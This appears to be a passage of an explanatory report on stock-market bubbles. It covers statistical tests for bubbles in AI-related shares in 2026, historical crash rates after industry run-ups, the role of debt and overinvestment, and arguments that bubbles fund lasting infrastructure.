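Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of prices alone. They estimate how today's price depends on yesterday's:

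price today = μ + δ × price yesterday + a random change

If δ is 1, the price may drift upwards, but a high price does not make the next rise any larger. If δ is above 1, the rises get larger as the price grows, which statisticians call explosive growth. With δ at 1 and a drift (μ) of $2 a day, a $100 share reaches $200 after 50 days. With δ at 1.02 and no drift, it also gains $2 on the first day, but after 50 days it reaches $269 and is gaining more than $5 a day.

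Sarkar and Wells apply a test of this kind to 12 large technology and chip companies:

1. Estimate δ from the first part of a share's price record.
2. Add one day's price and estimate it again, and repeat this to the end of the record.
3. Each time, multiply δ − 1 by the number of days so far. Record the start of a bubble when the result passes a line that it would cross only about 10% of the time if δ were really 1, and stays above it for two months.
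4. Record the end when the result drops below a second line and stays there for a month. The second line is set so that a real bubble would fall below it only about 10% of the time.

With 1,000 days of prices, the first line is about 0.69, so an estimate of δ just above 1.0007 crosses it. A run of unusually large price swings can push the estimate that high by chance. An older version of the test, by Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu, assumes that the typical size of price swings stays constant. It found bubbles in 11 of the 12 companies between 2022 and 2026. Sarkar and Wells, who allow that size to change, found bubbles in six.

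Their paper, dated May 2026, lists three of those bubbles as still under way: TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, since September 2025, and Alphabet and the memory maker Micron since October 2025. They found none in the Nasdaq Composite between 2020 and 2026, although the same method dates its earlier bubble from April 1995 to September 2000. The evidence for individual companies is weaker than these dates suggest, because only Micron's δ was clearly above 1 over the whole period since 2022.

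The end of a statistical bubble may mean little for an investor, as Nvidia's shares show. The test dates Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 (one chart in the paper gives January to August 2024). But the shares reached $147 in November 2024, and by October 2026 the company was worth well over 50% more than that price implied. The "collapse" in the test was a change in the pattern of growth, not a lasting fall in price. The method also allows only one bubble per stock, so it could not have identified a second one before the 2026 fall.

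The test was also a poor guide to what fell that autumn. It had shown bubbles still under way in May at both Micron and Alphabet. Micron dropped 13.9% on 20 November, but Alphabet held up much better than Nvidia. The Nasdaq fell 18%, although the test had shown no sign of a bubble in its earlier data.

A different method is to look for growth that keeps speeding up. Suppose a share takes 12 months to double, then six months, then three, and so on. Any number of these doublings would fit into 24 months, so the pattern has to break by then. Wang and Chen explain that log-periodic power law models fit such a curve to prices, with swings that come faster and faster, and estimate when it must end. Small changes in how the curve is fitted can change the estimate a great deal, and a boom can end in a plateau instead of a crash.

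Neither method shows whether the price was justified. Wang and Chen stress that explosive prices can reflect explosive growth in a company's business. That is a serious possibility here, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. They suggest testing the gap between price and estimated fundamental value instead. If both double, the gap stays the same in percentage terms and the test finds no bubble. But this requires an estimate of fundamental value, which is what people disagree about.

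Wang and Chen's paper is a review and a proposal, not a new test of AI shares. They recommend combining price patterns with valuations, measures of hype, new share sales and the returns on capital spending, separately for each part of the industry. As of May 2026 they judged that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", mainly in privately owned AI developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They thought actual sales supported the valuations of the largest listed suppliers much better. Nvidia's shares still fell, though Wang and Chen had warned that a strong chipmaker can be overpriced if investors expect a shortage to last for ever.

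### The four measures in early December

| Measure | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share prices | Nasdaq Composite 12.4% below its record, after a fall of 18.1%; China's STAR 50 had lost 40% by late October |
| New investment | Still rising; the four largest builders spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier |
| Defaults | No large AI borrower is known to have defaulted |
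| Idle capacity | Large connected clusters still scarce, with some surplus among smaller ones |

Only share prices have clearly begun to correct. In the United States, the fall does not yet count as a crash. The Nasdaq Composite would meet the 40% threshold only if it closed below about 16,560 by 6 October 2028, which is 32% below its level on 4 December. Because the Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, chip shares are a better test of the industry. The main chip index lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and another 6.4% on 4 December. Nvidia passed the threshold on 20 November, but the definition applies to an industry, not to a single company.

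## How often booms end in a crash, and what they leave behind

The autumn's fall in AI shares is not yet a crash. The famous booms of the past are famous because they crashed, so anyone who knows them will expect this one to crash too. But as Goetzmann (2015) writes in *Bubble Investing*, "bubbles are booms that went bad but not all booms are bad."

If 30 of 100 booms end in a crash, and historians write about 25 of those crashes but only 5 of the other 70 booms, then 83% of the booms they cover will have crashed, although the true rate is 30%. The same bias affects warning signs. Heavy trading before 20 of the 25 recorded crashes is useless as a signal if trading was just as heavy in most of the booms that historians left out. A fair count has to include every large rise, whether or not a crash followed.

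### Forty run-ups and 21 crashes

Greenwood and colleagues identified run-ups in 48 American industries. They counted a run-up when an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years, beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and returned at least 50% over five years. The five-year condition leaves out most industries that were only recovering from a slump. They dated each run-up from the first month that met all three conditions, and didn't count another in the same industry for two years.

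"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 ended in a crash within two years. The chance of a crash in an ordinary two-year period is 14%.

Software companies appear on the list three times. Their shares gained another 128% in the two years after the 1978 run-up and 42% after the 1992 run-up. Only the run-up of March 1999, the best remembered of the three, ended in a crash.

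The risk of a crash rises with the size of the run-up.

| Minimum rise over two years | Run-ups | Share that crashed | Share that beat Treasury bills by 40% over the next two years | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% |

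Results in other countries are similar. Of 107 run-ups in 31 countries, 53 crashed, though crashes were also more common there in ordinary times, at 24%.

The average return after the 40 American run-ups was 7% in the first year and zero over two years. The 19 industries that did not crash gained 46% over two years, which offset the average loss of 42% in the other 21. The whole stock market also returned about zero over those two years, so an investor who moved from the booming industry into other shares gained nothing on average.

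Even the industries that crashed usually rose further first. Their prices peaked about six months after they qualified as run-ups, having gained another 30%. Computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999, rose 113% over the next 17 months and then lost 68%. Someone who sold in March 1999 missed that rise but avoided an overall loss of about a third. Precious metal shares fell 48% after their 1979 run-up but still ended the two years after it 9% higher.

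### Which run-ups crashed

Some features differed between the run-ups that crashed and those that did not.

| At the time of the run-up | Later crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that had issued new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| Change over a year in the industry's volatility rank, out of 100 | +9 | −3 |
| Rise in the second year, as a share of the starting price | 123% | 91% |
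| Price of the whole market, relative to its average earnings over ten years | 25 | 19 |
| Trading volume rank, out of 100 | 67 | 70 |

Both groups had risen by about 50% in the first year, so the difference in speed came entirely from the second. The industries that crashed also tended to have larger gains among their younger companies. Trading was unusually heavy in both groups, so it did not help to tell them apart, though it received much attention during the internet boom. Nearly all of the booming industries had fast sales growth, so it was not a sign that an industry would avoid a crash.

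Anyone who tests enough warning signs will find some that seem to predict crashes. If 11 independent signs had no predictive value, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test (1 − 0.95¹¹). When Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this, only the acceleration in price still predicted American crashes under the strictest correction. Six signs passed a looser correction, which accepts that about a tenth of the findings may be false. Several of the same signs also predicted crashes in other countries, which is better evidence than passing either correction, although many of those booms happened at the same time as American ones.

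The sample contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests, because many of the run-ups belong to the same boom. Four of the 21 crashes followed run-ups in 1928 and 1929, and five followed run-ups in 1999 and 2000. Some booms include both run-ups that crashed and run-ups that did not. Entertainment shares qualified as a run-up in June 1967 and did not crash within two years, while real estate shares qualified eleven months later and did.

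If the 40 run-ups were independent, the 95% range for the true crash rate would be about 37% to 68%. Grouping them by period leaves perhaps 15 separate episodes, which widens the range to roughly 27% to 78%. Even the bottom of that range is well above 14%, so the finding that run-ups raise the risk of a crash is fairly secure, but the 53% figure is too imprecise for fine calculations.

### Whether to sell when the risk is one in two

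Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares in an industry whose share prices have just risen enough to count as a run-up. The table uses the average results from the American data, including a return of about 10% over two years on Treasury bills.

| Decision | Value after two years if the industry crashes | Value if it does not | Average at a crash rate of 21 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $58,000 | $146,000 | $100,000 |
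| Sell half | $84,000 | $128,000 | $105,000 |
| Sell everything | $110,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |

If she cares only about the average, she should sell when the chance of a crash is above p, where

146 − 88p = 110

so p is about 41%. Someone who would find the loss of $42,000 more painful than the gain of $46,000 would be pleasant should sell at a lower risk than that.

This makes selling look easier than it is. The $10,000 advantage is an average over a few dozen volatile episodes, and Greenwood and colleagues cannot distinguish it statistically from zero. Selling may also look like a mistake for a long time. In 12 of the 21 crashes, the fall took more than three months to begin, and in those cases the shares were up by an average of 22% after a year. A fund manager whose clients judge her every year could lose them before she turned out to be right, as Tiger Management did in 1999. Greenwood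 and colleagues found it almost impossible to beat the market over one year by leaving an industry after a run-up. Investors could have beaten it over two years or more by also using the warning signs, but they could have known which signs would work only in hindsight.

Borrowing changes the decision more than small differences in probability do. Suppose the investor owes $50,000 against her $100,000 of shares. In an average crash, the shares would first rise to $130,000 and then fall by 60% to $52,000, only $2,000 more than she owes. Her lender would probably have sold them before they fell that far, so she could not wait for a recovery. A one-in-two chance of a crash should therefore worry her far more than it should worry an owner with no debt.

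### Why national markets crash less often

Goetzmann examined 41 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014, including some that wars and revolutions wiped out. He found 72 cases in which a market doubled within a calendar year, usually measured in dollars.

| | Down by half after one year | Doubled after one year | Down by half after five years | Doubled after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a market doubled in a year | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% |
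| All years | 2% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

A doubling therefore raised the risk of a large loss, but most markets kept their gains. Much of the large gap between this result and a crash rate of 53% comes from how each study defines a crash.

Goetzmann compares prices at two dates and counts a crash if they fell by at least half, whereas Greenwood and colleagues count a 40% fall from any point along the way. Finland's market doubled in 1999, then lost 44% over two years and 56% over three. By five years it had recovered to 33% down, so Goetzmann's table does not count it as a crash. Applying the 40% rule over two years to his published year-end prices gives at least 15 crashes in 72 booms, or 21%. Monthly prices would probably add a few more, because year-end prices miss falls that reverse within the year.

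Much of the remaining gap probably reflects what each study counts as a boom. A national market contains many industries, so one industry's collapse does less damage to it. Goetzmann also includes recoveries from disasters, which the five-year condition would often exclude. Seven of his 72 doublings were in 1933, when markets were recovering from the Depression and a falling dollar was raising foreign prices measured in dollars. A market that has doubled from a very low level should be less likely to crash than one that was already expensive.

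A boom can also last so long that an investor who sells early does not live to see prices fall back. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, doubled in 1602, which cut their yield from 3% to 1.5%. They did not fall back to their old price until 1683.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extends Greenwood and colleagues' industry study to 2024 and repeats it on separate data from 1871 to 1938. The older data contain 52 booms and the newer data 48. In both, prices were roughly flat on average after a boom, as in the original study.

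The two teams disagree about the chance of further large gains after a boom. Goetzmann and his co-authors found that both crashes and further booms became more likely after an industry's stock prices doubled in a single year. They think a boom is mainly a sign that an industry's prices swing widely. Greenwood and colleagues found that further booms did not become more likely as run-ups grew, and that a run-up raised the risk of a crash even among industries with similar past volatility. The results may differ because doubling in one year is a more abrupt rise than the two-year rule requires. The disagreement matters to shareholders because a higher chance of large gains would compensate them for some of the extra risk.

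The investor Jeremy Grantham (2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion from a larger set of bubbles. *Valuing AI* defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. Among more than 300 such bubbles in shares and other assets, Grantham's firm identified only a few in which the old trend no longer applied. He expects American shares to return to trend "sooner or later".

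That prediction has no deadline, so years of high prices cannot disprove it. If an analyst fits the trend to the whole price record, including the years after a peak, a later fall pulls the trend down and makes the peak look more extreme than it did at the time. The studies with fixed deadlines are a better guide for someone who has to decide now, even though their samples are small.

### Bubbles after 51 innovations

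Another way to choose cases is to start with innovations. Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, listed 51 major innovations that reached the market between 1825 and 2000. They used statistical tests to look for a rapid rise and later decline in the share prices of the companies behind each one, and found this pattern for 37 of the 51, or 73%.

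Bubbles were larger when an innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it at its launch, and when it could make other products more valuable, as smartphones did for apps. Companies usually sold new shares during the bubble, and sold more when the bubble was bigger. Their shares still beat the market from the beginning of the bubble to its end.

This last result is good news only for people who bought early. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $300 and falls back to $130, while the market gains 10%. Someone who bought at $100 has beaten the market by 20 percentage points, but someone who bought at $300 has lost 57%. The companies did well by selling shares near the top, at the buyers' expense.

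The 73% figure shows that a technology's success does not protect its early investors from a bubble. It is not the chance that a boom will crash, because the list contains only innovations that turned out to be major, which nobody could have known for certain when they were new, and the test looks for any significant rise and decline rather than a 40% fall.

### Why debt makes the aftermath worse

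In *Leveraged Bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) studied bubbles in shares and housing in 17 countries over 140 years. Some did great damage to the economy while others had little effect, and the main difference was credit. Bubbles that accompanied a lending boom made a financial crisis more likely, and when they collapsed, recessions tended to be deeper and recoveries slower. Housing bubbles financed by credit were especially dangerous.

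One reason is that a lender's loss can reduce lending by much more than the amount lost. For example, a bank with $100 of loans might have to hold capital equal to at least 8% of them.

1. It starts with $8 of its owners' capital, and the other $92 comes from depositors.
2. Borrowers fail to repay $2, which leaves $6 of capital.
3. That is enough to support only $75 of loans (6/0.08).
4. Unless the bank can raise new capital, it has to shrink its loans from $98 to $75, partly by refusing customers who had nothing to do with the bubble.

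If shareholders with no debts had lost the same $2, they might have spent a few cents less each year. But a family that borrowed $240,000 to buy a $300,000 house still owes the money when the house is worth $200,000. It may spend less for years to pay down the loan, which helps explain why recoveries are slow.

The historical link does not prove that credit causes all of the extra damage. Optimism about the economy can increase both lending and spending, and losing it would hurt the economy even if nobody had borrowed. But regulators can measure credit during a boom, which nobody can confidently do with fundamental value.

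Economists disagree about how central banks should respond to booms. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2016) cite a calculation that interest rates high enough to prevent the American housing boom of the mid-2000s would have caused a worse slowdown than the Great Recession. They also cite economists who favour acting sooner, and warn that such estimates are imprecise. Limits on borrowing could do less damage than higher interest rates, because they target the debt that makes a boom dangerous without slowing the whole economy.

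### How past building can depress present output

Having too many houses or machines can make a country produce less, even though they are still there and the workers who built them could make something else. *Investment Hangover and the Great Recession* (Rognlie, Shleifer and Simsek, 2018) uses a model to explain when those workers don't move into other production. The paper focuses on housing, but its logic applies to other long-lived assets.

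Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion of goods and services a year. It needs houses worth $1,000 billion, and 4% of them wear out each year, so builders normally put up $40 billion of new ones a year. After a boom, the country has 20% more houses than it needs.

1. Builders stop work until the surplus has worn out, which removes $40 billion a year of spending.
2. The central bank cuts interest rates, so that other companies invest more and households spend more. If each percentage point brings $10 billion of extra spending, a cut of four points fills the gap. Construction workers find other jobs, and there is no general recession.
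3. If interest rates were only 2% to begin with, the central bank soon reaches zero. The cuts bring in $20 billion, and the other $20 billion is missing. Prices and wages do not fall quickly enough to make up for it, so output drops.
4. Companies outside construction now have fewer customers and idle machines of their own. They cut investment too, even though borrowing is cheap.
5. As the economy begins to recover, cheap borrowing outweighs weak sales and these companies invest heavily. Construction stays depressed until the surplus has gone.

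The length of the hangover depends on how quickly the surplus wears out. If all new building stops and demand does not grow, the time needed is

years = ln(1 + surplus)/−ln(1 − share that wears out each year)

An excess of houses would take about 4.5 years to wear out. The same excess of equipment that wears out at 20% a year would take only about 10 months. But the country would normally spend $200 billion a year replacing that equipment, so the drop in spending during those months would be five times as large as it would be for houses. Overbuilding short-lived assets such as AI chips could therefore cause a shorter but deeper drop in investment than overbuilding houses.

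The model fits the broad pattern of the Great Recession, in which other kinds of investment recovered while housing lagged. It does not establish how much of that recession came from surplus houses, because bank failures and families' struggles with debt would have reduced spending even without overbuilding. The mild recession of 2001 also fits the model, because the Federal Reserve had plenty of room to cut interest rates after the telecoms bust.

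### Do bubbles pay for what patient investors would not?

The economist Carlota Perez sees bubbles as a normal part of how economies adopt new technologies. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, including those of railways, electricity and computing. In the first phase of each, speculators pour money into the new industry, which builds far more infrastructure than can be used at the time. A crash follows, but the infrastructure survives, and in the second phase people and businesses in the rest of the economy learn to use it.

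William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, explains in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) why calmer investors would not fund a new kind of network. Nobody can calculate the return before people have found out what the network is good for. An investor who insists on a calculation will therefore decline, while a speculator who expects to sell his shares at a higher price next year does not need one. Janeway accepts that much of the money is wasted, but thinks some waste is unavoidable in finding out what works. He also distinguishes share bubbles from bank-financed ones, which do much more harm, as the evidence from Jordà and colleagues suggests.

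There is a sound economic argument that a bubble can leave a country better off, because owners rarely collect all the benefits of a network. Suppose a network costs $100 million to build, and its owners can expect to earn $60 million from it, in today's money. Its users will gain another $90 million in benefits that they don't pay for. Patient investors will refuse to build it, although the country would be $50 million better off. If a bubble persuades investors that they will earn $120 million, they will build the network and lose $40 million, but its users will still gain the $90 million.

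But investors in a bubble seldom build just one network. If three companies each build one, and one would have been enough, the country has spent $300 million to get benefits of about $150 million. Competition will lower prices, but most of that only moves money from owners to users. The net benefit of the bubble is also smaller if patient investors would have built the network ten years later anyway, because the bubble then adds only the benefits from those ten years.

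Evidence on company fundraising supports part of the theory. The innovators that Sorescu and colleagues studied raised more money in larger bubbles, and companies can spend that money on things that lenders would not finance. But the optimism that leads investors to fund useful projects also leads them to fund too many, and heavy share issuance was one of the signs that a run-up would crash.

High share prices do not necessarily produce more or better inventions. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) examined more than a million patents and found that, during bubbles, an innovation raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' shares hardly moved, although their profits later suffered. Haddad and his co-authors attribute this to disagreement over which companies will win. Each company's shareholders believe in their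 own company, so investors as a whole pay for more winners than there can be, much as telecoms companies planned for more customers than existed. In this theory, according to UCLA Anderson Review, speculation has no significant effect on the number or quality of companies' patents. This weakens the argument that bubbles spur invention, but it matters less for Perez and Janeway, who defend bubbles mainly on the basis of infrastructure.

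Infrastructure built during a boom has to last until people need it if it is to be useful later. If demand arrives ten years late, a railway embankment that lasts a century still has 90% of its life left, while equipment that lasts six years has already been scrapped. British railways and American fibre fit the theory well because both were still useful long after their investors had lost money. When a boom pays for short-lived equipment, any lasting benefit has to come from the buildings and power lines around it or from what people learned by using it.

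The theory also has a selection problem, because Perez starts with technologies that changed the world, so every bubble she examines left something valuable behind. The 21 crashes in the American industry data include tobacco in 1961, restaurants and hotels in 1972, and precious metals in 1979, and none of these booms was needed to build the infrastructure of a technological revolution.

Even a boom based on real innovation can do harm. In 1720, shares in London's South Sea Company rose by a factor of 7.5, and shares in two marine insurers rose by a factor of more than 10. Goetzmann and two co-authors argue that investors had sensible reasons for excitement, including Atlantic trade and new forms of insurance. But that year Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which restricted the sale and trading of shares in unauthorised companies. According to Goetzmann, the law set back the use of the stock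 market to finance British business.
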